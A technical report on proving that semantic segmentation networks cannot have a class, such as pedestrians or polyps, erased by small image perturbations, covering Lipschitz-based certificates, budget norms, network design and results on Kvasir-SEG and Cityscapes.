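# Certifying semantic segmentation models against perturbations that erase a class

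## What it means to erase a class, and what a guarantee against it says

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class from a fixed list, such as "road", "sky" or "person". Neural networks do this well, but as in other tasks, someone who knows the network can often compute a change to the image that is too faint for a person to notice and drastically alters the output. Such a change can make a whole class disappear from the output, for example by making the model label the pedestrians in a photograph as road.

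Certifying a segmentation model against class erasure means trying to prove that no input change below a given size can make a class disappear from the model's output. "Small change" and "disappear" can each be defined in several ways, and a guarantee under one definition may give no protection under another.

### From scores to a mask

For each pixel, a segmentation model computes one score per class. These scores are the logits. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, and the resulting map of classes is the mask. Write $f^k(x)_\omega$ for the logit of class $k$ at pixel $\omega$ of image $x$. The predicted class is then

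$$\hat y_\omega(x) = \arg\max_k f^k(x)_\omega .$$

The gap between the highest and the second-highest logit is the margin at that pixel.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents street images from 50 cities, 5,000 of them with careful pixel-level labels, and a benchmark that scores 19 classes. Each image measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so a model computes about 40 million logits for it. Suppose that at one pixel of a pedestrian's coat the logit for "person" is 4.1, the logit for "building" is 3.8, and all others are far lower. The model predicts "person" with a margin of 0.3. A perturbation that lowers the "person" logit by 0.2 and raises the "building" logit by 0.2 changes the prediction to "building".

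The endoscopy example has only two classes, polyp and background. *Kvasir-SEG* (Jha, Smedsrud and colleagues, 2019) provides 1,000 images of polyps, growths on the lining of the gut that can precede colorectal cancer, each with a mask that separates the two classes. *RRTS Dataset* (2025), a later colonoscopy benchmark, lists Kvasir-SEG among the most popular open datasets for the task. To motivate the dataset, Jha and colleagues cite studies in which colonoscopies missed 14 to 30% of polyps, depending on type and size. If a perturbation erases the polyp class, the model outputs an empty mask, the same mask a good model would give for a healthy stretch of colon.

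### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation $\delta$ is an array of numbers that the attacker adds to an image $x$ of the same shape. Every value in $x+\delta$ must stay within the range permitted for images. The perturbation's size is either its ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single value, or its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm the perturbation may have.

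Limits on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow very different perturbations. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255, or eight grey levels, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 13.9. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, an attacker could change every value by about a seventh of a grey level, or a single value by about 64 grey levels.

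A value such as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can't be interpreted without the norm and the pixel scale, and papers differ on both. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) follows the common choice of ℓ∞ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on the unit scale. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) also uses ℓ∞ but measures $\varepsilon$ in grey levels, so its $\varepsilon = 10$ corresponds to 10/255 on the unit scale. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), whose certificates bear most directly on erasure, uses ℓ2.

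### Which pixels count as the class

Fix an image $x$ and a class $c$, and collect the pixels where the model predicts $c$ before anyone has touched the image:

$$S_c = \{\omega : \hat y_\omega(x) = c\}.$$

For a perturbed image, the erased share is the fraction of $S_c$ that now has some other class:

$$e_c(\delta) = \frac{|\{\omega \in S_c : \hat y_\omega(x+\delta) \neq c\}|}{|S_c|}.$$

Class erasure is complete if $e_c = 1$ and partial at level $\gamma$ if $e_c \ge \gamma$, for instance with $\gamma = 0.9$. Fischer and colleagues chose the same starting set when they made a network stop recognising people, because they wanted to fool the network relative to its actual prediction. They scored an attack by the percentage of these pixels that changed. Massena and colleagues also use this set for what they call a "vanishing attack", the worst case in which as many polyp pixels as possible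 are reclassified as benign.

The definition covers only the pixels in $S_c$. If a perturbation removes every "person" pixel from the pavement but creates new ones in the sky, it still counts as complete erasure. Making the class appear nowhere in the output is harder, because it requires complete erasure and no pixels of the class outside $S_c$. A proof that rules out complete erasure therefore rules out this outcome too. It also rules out successful targeted removal attacks, which prescribe what replaces the class, if they require every one of its pixels to change.

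One could instead start from the true labels and let $T_c$ be the set of pixels that a human annotator has marked as $c$. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of $T_c$ that the model does not assign to $c$. $T_c$ differs from $S_c$, the set of pixels the model assigns to $c$ without an attack, whenever the model makes mistakes about $c$. If the model overlooks a polyp entirely, the FNR is 1 with no attacker present, while $S_c$ is empty and there is nothing to erase. If it marks a fold of healthy tissue as polyp, those pixels belong to $S_c$, and erasing them would be an improvement.

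The choice of set depends on whether labels are available. On a labelled test set, the FNR is closer to what a doctor cares about. There are no labels during an examination, and for that case Massena and colleagues propose stability, the share of a chosen set of pixels that keep their original prediction. For $S_c$, stability is $1 - e_c$.

A third measure, class IoU (intersection over union), also needs labels. It divides the number of pixels that are $c$ in both the prediction and the labels by the number that are $c$ in at least one of them:

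$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives. An attacker can lower it by removing correct pixels of the class or by painting the class where it does not belong. A low worst-case IoU for "person" is thus compatible with an attack that erases few people and invents many. A worst-case IoU that provably stays above zero does at least exclude an output without any person.

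### Two questions, stated for erasure

Massena and colleagues observe that work on robust segmentation mixes two questions. How bad can performance get at a given budget? And how much budget does an attacker need to reach a given level of damage? They turn each into a definition. Let $h$ be any performance measure for which higher is better. The worst-case performance at budget $\varepsilon$ is

$$h_\varepsilon(x,y) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} h(f(x+\delta), y),$$

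where $y$ is the reference, either the true labels or the model's own clean prediction. For the second question, let $\kappa$ be a rule that returns 1 when the damage is large enough and 0 otherwise. Their generalized robustness radius is

$$R_\kappa(x,y) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ gives } \kappa[h(f(x+\delta),y)] = 1\}.$$

For class erasure, $h$ is the share of $S_c$ that survives. The first question is then how small that share can get at budget $\varepsilon$. The second is how large the erasure radius $R_{c,\gamma}$ is, meaning the smallest budget at which an attacker can change a share $\gamma$ of the class. When $\gamma = 1$, this is the radius for complete erasure.

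Both quantities are defined for a single image. If a paper gives one radius for a whole dataset, that radius is usually a mean, and the smallest radius for any one image may be far lower.

### Bounds from above and from below

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a network of practical size, but one can bound them above and below. The two bounds come from opposite kinds of evidence.

An attack searches for a perturbation that erases the class. If it finds a $\delta$ of norm 1.2 that does so, the erasure radius is at most 1.2, which anyone can verify by running the model on the perturbed image. The true radius may be much smaller, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

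A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) attacked a standard segmentation network on Cityscapes and counted an attack as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels were wrong. An established method needed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 to succeed on about three quarters of the images. Their own method succeeded on all of them, against the same network, with less than 0.55/255. Relying on the older method would have overstated the network's robustness by a factor of about fifteen. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe this as the common pattern with defences that lack proofs, which hold against known attacks until somebody writes a stronger one or tunes an old one better.

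A certificate is a proof that the class survives every perturbation within the budget, including those no one has thought of, so a certificate of 0.3 means that the erasure radius is at least 0.3. The proof may come from a bound on how fast the logits can change, or from statistics over many noisy copies of the image, in which case it holds only with a stated probability. The guarantee also covers perturbations that aren't malicious, such as sensor noise of norm 0.2.

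With these two invented numbers, erasure is impossible for perturbations below 0.3 and possible at 1.2 and above. Nobody knows whether it is possible between those values. A small certificate is not evidence that the model is fragile, because the proof technique may be crude.

For the surviving share at a fixed budget, the certificate also gives a lower bound on the true worst case, and an attack gives an upper bound. The bounds are reversed for the FNR because a higher FNR is worse. The certified FNR is an upper bound on the worst case, and the FNR that an attack achieves is a lower bound.

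A certificate of stability does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it remains confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A large erasure radius for "polyp" on a fold of healthy tissue means that the false alarm is hard to remove. A missed polyp has no erasure radius. Certificates for the false negative rate (FNR) do take correctness into account, but only on labelled images.

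### Why pixel accuracy can hide the loss

Most certificates for segmentation concern pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled with the correct class. For example, a model might correctly label all 400 pixels of a 20 by 20 image that has 260 pixels of road, 100 of building, 32 of sky and 8 of person. Perturbation A makes the model label the eight person pixels as road, while perturbation B makes it label eight road pixels along a kerb as building.

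| | Clean image | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Mean IoU over the four classes | 100% | 74% | 97% |
| IoU of "person" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Erased share of "person" | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Pixel accuracy does not distinguish between the two. A certificate guaranteeing 98% accuracy on this image would still hold if the only pedestrian in it were erased from the segmentation.

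An accuracy guarantee rules out complete erasure of a class only if it allows fewer than $|S_c|$ errors in the whole image, because erasing a class that the model had labeled correctly adds $|S_c|$ errors. A pedestrian of 50 by 100 pixels fills about 0.24% of a Cityscapes frame, so the guaranteed accuracy must exceed 99.76%. The ordinary network that Massena and colleagues trained on Cityscapes reached 94.41% accuracy with no perturbation. A certified accuracy figure is therefore close to useless, on its own, for a class this small. The single-pixel certificates behind this figure may still be informative if one sums them over the class instead of over the image.

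Real attacks show the same effect. Halmosi and colleagues attacked models on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. In their bird examples, the small birds vanished completely, while a large one survived better. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would still get 74% of them right. Class IoU penalises this failure more, but Cordts and colleagues warn that it also favours objects that cover a large area when computed over a whole test set.

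### Why a threshold is often better than complete erasure

Complete erasure is hard for an attacker because it fails if even one pixel of $S_c$ keeps its predicted class. A guarantee against it is therefore easier to obtain but less valuable.

Suppose a polyp covers 1,000 pixels. Each pixel has a radius, a perturbation budget below which its prediction provably cannot change. The radius is 0.05 for 990 of the pixels and 0.6 for the other ten. Erasing the whole polyp requires changing those ten as well, so it is impossible with a budget below 0.6. But an attacker who wants to erase only 90% of the polyp needs just 900 of the 990 weaker pixels, and this argument rules out that attack only for budgets below 0.05. The 0.6 certificate would still be correct if a smaller perturbation shrank the predicted mask to ten pixels.

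Rony and colleagues make the corresponding point about attacks, arguing that a model that gets all but a few pixels wrong has failed from a security perspective. They set their threshold at 99% of pixels and admit that the exact number is arbitrary. Requiring an optimiser to change every last pixel also tends to produce a larger perturbation, and so a looser upper bound. Massena and colleagues use 90% when they report the budget needed to make a predicted polyp vanish.

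Results at different thresholds do not transfer freely. Since changing more pixels can never take less budget,

$$R_{c,0.5} \le R_{c,0.9} \le R_{c,1}.$$

A certificate against 90% erasure therefore also rules out complete erasure, but a certificate against complete erasure does not rule out 90% erasure. For attacks, the implication is reversed, since a perturbation that removes the whole class gives an upper bound on all three radii, while one that removes 90% of it gives no upper bound on the radius for complete erasure. The two thresholds can coincide for very small objects, such as the eight-pixel pedestrian above, where 90% rounds up to all eight pixels.

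## A proof from the Lipschitz constant

Massena and colleagues derive their certificates from the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the logits can change with the image. From $L$ and the logits for the unperturbed image, they compute a perturbation budget below which no attacker can erase a class. They only need to run the network once and sort the pixels, without searching for an attack.

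### From the image to the logits

The ℓp norm of an array is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of its absolute values. Setting $p = 2$ gives the ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as $p$ grows. A network $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz in this norm if any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfy

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_p \le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|_p .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the whole array of logits, one for every class at every pixel. The inequality limits their combined change, so for any finite $p$, the more the logits at one pixel change, the less those at other pixels can change.

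Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of norm at most $\varepsilon$, and call the resulting change in the logits $\alpha = f(x+\delta)-f(x)$. The inequality gives $\|\alpha\|_p \le L\varepsilon$. Whatever the attacker does to the image within this budget, the new logits lie in a ball of radius $L\varepsilon$ around the old ones. To rule out erasure, it is enough to show that no output perturbation in this ball (no change made directly to the logits) erases the class. For any performance measure $h$,

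$$h_\varepsilon(x,y) \;\ge\; \min_{\|\alpha\|_p \le L\varepsilon} h(f(x)+\alpha,\,y).$$

The right side, unlike the left, involves only a fixed array of logits and a ball, and for erasure it has an exact solution.

### The price of one pixel

In the earlier example, the pixel on the pedestrian's coat has a logit of 4.1 for "person" and 3.8 for "building". Someone who could edit the logits directly could close this gap by lowering "person" by 0.3 or raising "building" by 0.3, and either edit has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3. Lowering "person" by 0.15 and raising "building" by 0.15 also closes the gap, with a smaller norm of $\sqrt{0.15^2+0.15^2} \approx 0.212$.

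In general, let $M_\omega$ be the margin at pixel $\omega$. Lowering the top logit by $u$ and raising the second by $v$ brings them level when $u+v = M_\omega$. For $p > 1$, the norm $(u^p+v^p)^{1/p}$ is smallest when $u = v = M_\omega/2$, which gives

$$2^{1/p}\cdot\frac{M_\omega}{2} = 2^{(1-p)/p}\,M_\omega .$$

Every other class starts at least as far behind, so no other route is cheaper. A budget of $\varepsilon$ on the image buys at most $L\varepsilon$ of movement in the logits, and dividing by $L$ converts the price back into a budget on the image. This is the pixel radius:

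$$R_\omega = 2^{(1-p)/p}\,\frac{M_\omega}{L}, \qquad\text{which for } p=2 \text{ is } \frac{M_\omega}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The pixel on the coat has a radius of 0.212 if $L = 1$ but 0.00212 if $L = 100$. A margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness. Multiplying every logit by ten would multiply both the margin and $L$ by ten and leave the radius unchanged.

Brau and colleagues give the same formula for ordinary classification, where a model assigns one class to the whole image. Segmentation needs a further step, because erasing a class means changing the predicted class of many pixels with a single perturbation.

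### Adding up the pixels

Each pixel has its own set of logits, so the edits that change two different pixels never touch the same entry of the array. The $p$-th power of the norm is a sum over entries, and the prices of separate pixels therefore add once one raises them to the power $p$. An output perturbation that changes every pixel in a set $T$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{\omega\in T}(L R_\omega)^p \;\le\; \|\alpha\|_p^p \;\le\; (L\varepsilon)^p .$$

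The constant cancels. For complete erasure, $T$ is the whole of $S_c$, the set of pixels where the model first predicts class $c$, and the erasure radius obeys

$$R_{c,1} \;\ge\; \Bigl(\sum_{\omega\in S_c} R_\omega^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose the class covers four pixels with ℓ2 radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their squares sum to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30, so erasing the class completely requires a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at least $\sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.548$. Considering each pixel separately gives a lower bound of only 0.4, the largest of the four radii.

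Adding the squared radii also bounds how many pixels an attacker can remove with a smaller perturbation. At $\varepsilon = 0.35$, the squared radii of the changed pixels can total at most $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. The two smallest are 0.01 and 0.04, which total 0.05. Adding the third would bring the total to 0.14, which exceeds the limit, so at most two pixels can change. Certifying each pixel separately would give a bound of three, because three of the radii lie below 0.35.

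Massena (2026), in *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, describes this as a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity. Each pixel has a cost and a profit, and the attacker has a bounded budget. Knapsack problems can be hard when profits differ, but here every pixel counts the same. Any set of $n$ pixels costs at least as much as the $n$ cheapest, so it is optimal to sort the pixels and add from the smallest. Writing $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots$ for the sorted radii over $S_c$, the largest number of pixels that can change is

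$$N_c(\varepsilon) = \max\Bigl\{n : \sum_{k=1}^{n} R_{(k)}^p \le \varepsilon^p\Bigr\},$$

and the erased share is at most $N_c(\varepsilon)/|S_c|$. The same sorted list answers the question in the other direction. To erase a share $\gamma$ of the class, the attacker must change $n_\gamma = \lceil\gamma|S_c|\rceil$ pixels, so

$$R_{c,\gamma} \;\ge\; \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{n_\gamma} R_{(k)}^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

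Massena and colleagues sometimes use the threshold $\gamma$ for the accuracy that remains and sometimes for the share of pixels that change. In this report, $\gamma$ is always the share of pixels erased.

Adding the squared radii can give a much larger certified budget. The polyp of 1,000 pixels discussed earlier had 990 pixels with a radius of 0.05 and ten with a radius of 0.6. Taken one at a time, those radii ruled out 90% erasure only for budgets below 0.05. If they are ℓ2 radii that all come from one Lipschitz bound, changing 900 of the weaker pixels requires a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at least $\sqrt{900\times0.05^2} = 1.5$, which is thirty times the earlier bound. For complete erasure, the bound rises from 0.6 to about 2.46.

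This step is valid only because $L$ limits the combined movement of all the logits. With a separate bound for each pixel, the radii could not be added, since one perturbation might use its full norm against every pixel at once. The benefit of adding also depends on the norm. As $p$ grows, the $p$-th root of the sum approaches the largest radius, so under an ℓ∞ bound the four pixels above would have a combined radius of 0.4, and adding would gain nothing. The networks of Massena and colleagues have a known Lipschitz constant in ℓ2.

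### Why small objects are hardest to protect

If all $n$ pixels of an object have the same ℓ2 radius $r$, erasing the object costs at least

$$\sqrt{n r^2} = r\sqrt n .$$

A pedestrian of 5,000 pixels with $r = 0.05$ has a certified erasure radius of 3.54. A more distant pedestrian of 50 pixels, with equally confident predictions at each pixel, has a radius of 0.354. An attacker with a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$ can erase at most $(\varepsilon/r)^2$ pixels, whatever the size of the object. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, that is 25 pixels, which is 0.5% of the near pedestrian and half of the distant one.

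Part of this follows from how the ℓ2 norm measures size. Each pixel has three colour values, so changing every value in an $n$-pixel object by the same amount $a$ gives a perturbation of norm $a\sqrt{3n}$. A bound of $r\sqrt n$ then corresponds to $a = r/\sqrt3$, so the same faint tint would be needed for an object of any size. But the budget covers the whole image, and an attacker may concentrate all of it on the few pixels that matter for a small object.

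A certificate for a class can hide this weakness when the class contains several objects. If both pedestrians appear in one image, erasing the whole "person" class requires a perturbation of size at least $0.05\times\sqrt{5050} \approx 3.55$, almost the same as for the near pedestrian alone. A perturbation a tenth that size might erase the distant pedestrian without contradicting the certificate. Certifying against 90% erasure instead does not help, because the distant pedestrian makes up only 1% of the class. Massena and colleagues partly avoid the problem by splitting predictions into groups of adjacent pixels with the same class and certifying each group, but two people who overlap in the image would still form one group.

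For their Cityscapes illustration, they let the user choose how many pixels of a group $S$ must keep their class, instead of what share. The calculation hardly changes. If at least $m$ pixels must keep their class, the attacker must change $|S|-m+1$ pixels. A fixed number may suit a system that brakes only when some minimum area is labeled "person".

### Changing the pixels or the reference

The calculation so far starts from the model's own prediction, so it bounds both stability and the "vanishing attack" without labels. The sort also shows which pixels would change first, and Massena and colleagues use this to draw the worst mask the bound allows.

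The false negative rate requires sorting the labelled pixels $T_c$ instead. Any that the model already misclassifies get a radius of zero, since the attacker need not change them, and come first in the sorted list. Suppose $T_c$ has 100 pixels, the model misses 12 of them on the clean image, and the attacker can flip at most 20 more within the budget. The false negative rate under attack is then at most 32%. If the model had already missed 60, the certified budget for pushing the rate to 50% would be zero.

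Applying the same procedure to every pixel gives a certificate for pixel accuracy. Restricting the sort to $S_c$ counts only the changes that contribute to the erasure and requires no more computation.

The proof also covers attacks that replace the class with a specific one. For an attacker to turn the coat into "road", the "road" logit must exceed the "person" logit, so the gap between these two logits replaces the margin in the formula for the pixel radius. With a "road" logit of 1.1, the gap is 3.0, compared with a margin of 0.3, and the radius is ten times as large. The result is a valid lower bound on the perturbation needed for a targeted removal attack. It remains valid if the attacker must also leave the rest of the mask unchanged, since a further restriction cannot reduce the perturbation needed.

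### Class IoU and false positives

Class IoU takes more work, because false positives lower it as well as lost pixels. Let $a$ be the number of true "person" pixels that have another prediction under attack, and $b$ the number of other pixels predicted as "person". Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|T_c|-a}{|T_c|+b}.$$

Removing a correct pixel requires closing the gap between the "person" logit and the runner-up. Creating a false one requires closing the gap between the top logit and the "person" logit at that pixel. Pixels that are wrong from the start require no change. Both kinds of change draw on the same budget, so Massena and colleagues sort each kind into a list, from the smallest required perturbation to the largest. For every possible $a$, they take the first $a$ removals, use the remaining budget for as many false positives as possible in list order, and keep the split with the lowest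 IoU. Taking the first $a$ removals and the first $b$ false positives uses the least budget for any pair $(a,b)$, so this search finds the exact minimum IoU over output perturbations.

As an example of the split, take the same four pixels with radii 0.1 to 0.4, all correctly predicted as "person", and add 400 background pixels, each with a radius of 0.02 for turning into "person". Set $\varepsilon = 0.35$.

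| Person pixels removed | Squared budget used for removal | False person pixels created | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 1.29% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 281 | 1.05% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 181 | 1.08% |

The worst split removes only one of the four person pixels and uses the remaining pixel changes to add false positives, so the mask keeps three quarters of the person even though its IoU is about 1%. Such an IoU is hard to interpret as evidence about erasure without the false negative rate.

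The paper's formula for the IoU costs uses the raw gap between logits and omits the factor $2^{(1-p)/p}/L$ that appears in the pixel radius, although the derivations for accuracy, stability and the false negative rate include it. With $L = 1$ and $p = 2$, the raw gap is $\sqrt2$ times the valid cost, so a calculation that followed the printed formula would overstate the perturbation an attack needs. Massena and colleagues refer readers to their codebase for the procedure and do not say whether the code behind their IoU figures includes the factor. If it does not, a value published for budget $\varepsilon$ holds only up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$, or about 71% of that budget. Massena's website lists the paper as a preprint.

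### Where the bound is loose

The sorting step is exact, so all of the slack comes from replacing the outputs that an attacker can produce with the ball that contains them.

Many points in that ball correspond to no image. Suppose that brightening the image raises the polyp logit at one pixel and lowers it at another. If the attacker could change only brightness, no perturbation would lower both logits. The ball still contains output perturbations that lower both, and the certificate has to assume that the attacker can choose them. The ball also contains perturbations that change one pixel's logits by the full $L\varepsilon$ and leave its neighbours' logits unchanged. Such isolated changes may be impossible in a convolutional network, because the logits of neighbouring pixels depend on overlapping regions of the image.

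Massena and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that output perturbations become less feasible as the budget grows. They warn that no attack may be able to produce the worst-case polyp masks in their figures. A tighter method would use the fact that each output pixel depends on a limited part of the image, as some collective certificates based on random noise do. Massena and colleagues leave this to future work and say it should still run in real time.

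The second source of slack is that $L$ is global. It has to hold for every pair of images, including images no camera would record, and for every direction of change. Near a particular photograph, the logits may change much more slowly. Brau and colleagues explain the consequence for a two-class classifier whose score is positive on one side of the decision boundary and negative on the other. If the slope of the score is never more than 1, the score cannot exceed the distance to the boundary, and it equals that distance only if the slope is exactly 1 along the whole shortest path. If the average slope along that path is 0.25, the true distance is four times the score, which serves as the certificate.

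There is also a smaller loss because the proof does not use the constraint that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. An attacker cannot darken a black pixel, but the ball includes perturbations that would.

All these simplifications favour the attacker, so the certificate remains valid but is smaller than it might be. If the value of $L$ is too low, however, the certificate could be false, so the proof depends on how the network is built.

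### Building a network with a known constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a given network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large networks. An upper bound is easy to compute by multiplying the constants of the layers. If one layer stretches differences by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. For an ordinary network, the product is usually far too large to be useful. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 640 million, and the pixel on the coat, with its margin of 0.3, would have a certified radius of about $3\times10^{-10}$.

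Massena and colleagues therefore constrain the layers from the start, so that each layer's constant, and hence their product, is at most 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ has an ℓ2 constant equal to the largest singular value of $W$, which is the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. Dividing $W$ by this value would bring the constant down to 1, but it would also reduce the stretch in every other direction. If a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, the division turns these factors into 1 and 0.25. After twenty such layers, a signal in the weaker direction has shrunk by a factor of about a trillion. The network's constant would still be at most 1, but the logits would barely react to much of the image, and their margins would shrink.

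Orthogonal layers avoid this. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, and it then preserves the length of every vector. A training procedure can push a matrix towards orthogonality with a penalty, but Brau and colleagues point out that the result is only close to orthogonal, which no longer guarantees that the layer's constant is at most 1. If each of fifty layers had a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the bound for the whole network would be about 1.64, and a certificate computed with $L = 1$ could be too large by that factor.

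It is safer to make violations of the limit impossible. Training adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer applies an orthogonal matrix computed from $\theta$ by a fixed formula. Brau and colleagues describe several such formulas, including $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$, which is orthogonal for every square $\theta$. Convolutions are harder because the same small kernel acts at every position, and the limit has to hold for its effect on the whole image. Massena and colleagues use the existing libraries Orthogonium and DEEL-LIP for these layers. The formulas slow training, but less so with larger batches, because they take the same amount of computation for any number of images. In one test, the slowdown was a factor of 2.36 with 30 images per batch and 1.09 with 100. After training, one can usually store the resulting weights and run the network at normal speed.

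The parts of a segmentation network other than matrix multiplications also affect its Lipschitz constant. Massena and colleagues start from DeepLabV3, a convolutional architecture that processes features at several scales in parallel branches and then joins the results. These branches can raise the constant even when each path has a constant of 1, and so can skip connections, which join a block's input with its output. Adding the outputs of $N$ such paths can multiply a difference between inputs by $N$, so Massena and colleagues divide the sum by $N$. Concatenating the outputs, which stacks them without adding, can multiply the difference by $\sqrt N$, so they divide the result by $\sqrt N$. For example, they divide the output of four concatenated branches by 2.

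Batch normalisation, a standard component, is another obstacle. It subtracts the mean of each feature channel and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps values in a convenient range during training. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the division magnifies differences a hundredfold. The network instead uses batch centring, which only subtracts the mean. Subtracting the same number from two inputs doesn't change their difference, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Without the division, the features could become too small, so the network also uses a scaling rule that keeps their typical magnitude steady.

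### Large margins have to come from training

A known Lipschitz constant $L$ makes certificates valid, but their radii can still be small. For a fixed $L$, the radius depends only on the margin, and training purely for accuracy does little to increase margins beyond what correct classification requires. When Massena and colleagues trained a Lipschitz network on Cityscapes for accuracy alone, its decisions were too brittle for useful certificates.

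The remedy is a training loss that rewards margins. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss for this purpose,

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - M\bigr),$$

where $M$ is now the lead of the correct class over its closest rival, and is negative if the prediction is wrong. The loss is zero exactly when the prediction is correct with a radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Massena and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, with a temperature parameter that sets the balance between accuracy and margins. In their convention, a high temperature favours accuracy. For the networks that they certify, they choose a lower one and give up some clean accuracy in return for larger radii.

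Both losses are computed pixel by pixel, and neither measures whether a class survives. When the loss is averaged over a full Cityscapes frame, the pedestrian of 5,000 pixels receives about 0.24% of the weight, unless the designer weights rare classes more heavily. Training may therefore give little help to a class that is already hard to protect because it covers few pixels.

Most of this design carries over to related tasks. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applies Lipschitz constraints to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels.

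### Why standard attention does not fit

Massena and colleagues exclude architectures based on attention, the central operation in transformer networks. An attention layer splits its input into pieces, such as patches of an image, compares each piece with the others by multiplying their features, and uses the results as weights to mix the pieces. The layer therefore multiplies the input by quantities that depend on the input. The simplest such function is $x^2$, whose slope $2x$ grows without limit, so no single $L$ holds for all inputs. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for the same reason. Over a bounded set of inputs, such as images with values between 0 and 1, the slope has a maximum, but the design does not guarantee that it is small enough for a useful certificate.

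One proposed substitute compares pieces by their squared distance instead of their product. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the number of pieces grows. That is a particular drawback in segmentation, where fine masks need many small pieces. Another design, LipsFormer, replaces each component of a transformer with a Lipschitz version, and compares pieces by a scaled cosine similarity. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

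## What the Lipschitz certificates show on real images

Massena and colleagues tested their certificates on convolutional networks modelled on DeepLabV3, using three datasets. Kvasir-SEG, which contains images of polyps at 256 by 256 pixels, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes at 1,024 by 1,024, are relevant to class erasure. They used the third, Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains photographs of cats and dogs, mostly to compare methods. All budgets below are ℓ2 norms, presumably for pixel values between 0 and 1.

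### Polyps

For the polyps, they certified the false negative rate (FNR), the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. The certified ceiling on the FNR is 0.612 at a budget of 0.1, 0.768 at 0.2 and 0.871 at 0.3. An attacker needs a mean budget of at least 0.423 to reach an FNR of 0.7, at least 0.563 to reach 0.85 and at least 0.675 to reach 0.95.

The FNR ceilings are probably averages over images, as the required budgets explicitly are. Massena and colleagues paraphrase them as a promise that no attack within the budget can push the FNR that high, which sounds like a limit for every image. But if the network completely misses even one polyp in the test set, the FNR for that image is 1 before any attack, so no ceiling below 1 could hold for every image. If the ceilings are averages, then on average at least 38.8% of a polyp's pixels are still classified as polyp under any attack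 of norm 0.1.

Such an average also gives a modest guarantee against complete erasure. If 0.612 is the mean over images, at most 61.2% of the images can have a ceiling of 1. In the other 38.8% or more, some part of the polyp provably survives, though it may be only a few pixels. By the same argument, this guarantee holds for at least 23.2% of the images at a budget of 0.2 and 12.9% at 0.3.

An average FNR ceiling of 0.871 at a budget of 0.3 can be consistent with a mean required budget of 0.563 for an FNR of 0.85 if the images differ a lot. For a single image, the two figures would contradict each other, because a ceiling of 0.871 at 0.3 means that 0.3 might be enough to reach 0.85. Suppose the bound allows four of five images to lose their whole polyp at a budget of 0.1, while the fifth needs 2.4 to reach an FNR of 0.85. The mean required budget is then $(4\times0.1+2.4)/5 = 0.56$, and the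 average ceiling at 0.3 is at least 0.8. Both numbers are close to the published ones, even though the certificate guarantees little for four of the five images.

The published ceilings start at a budget of 0.1, with no value for clean images. Some of the 0.612 must come from pixels that the network misses even without an attack, but the table doesn't show how much.

One polyp in the paper's appendix looks much safer than these averages. The network misses only 1% of it on the clean image, and its certified ceiling at a budget of 0.25 is 0.14, about a sixth of the average ceiling, which must lie between 0.768 and 0.871. A nearly perfect clean mask helps, and a large polyp would too. The network may also be different, since the appendix lists the smallest of the team's four configurations for these pictures, while the general settings list a larger one for Kvasir-SEG.

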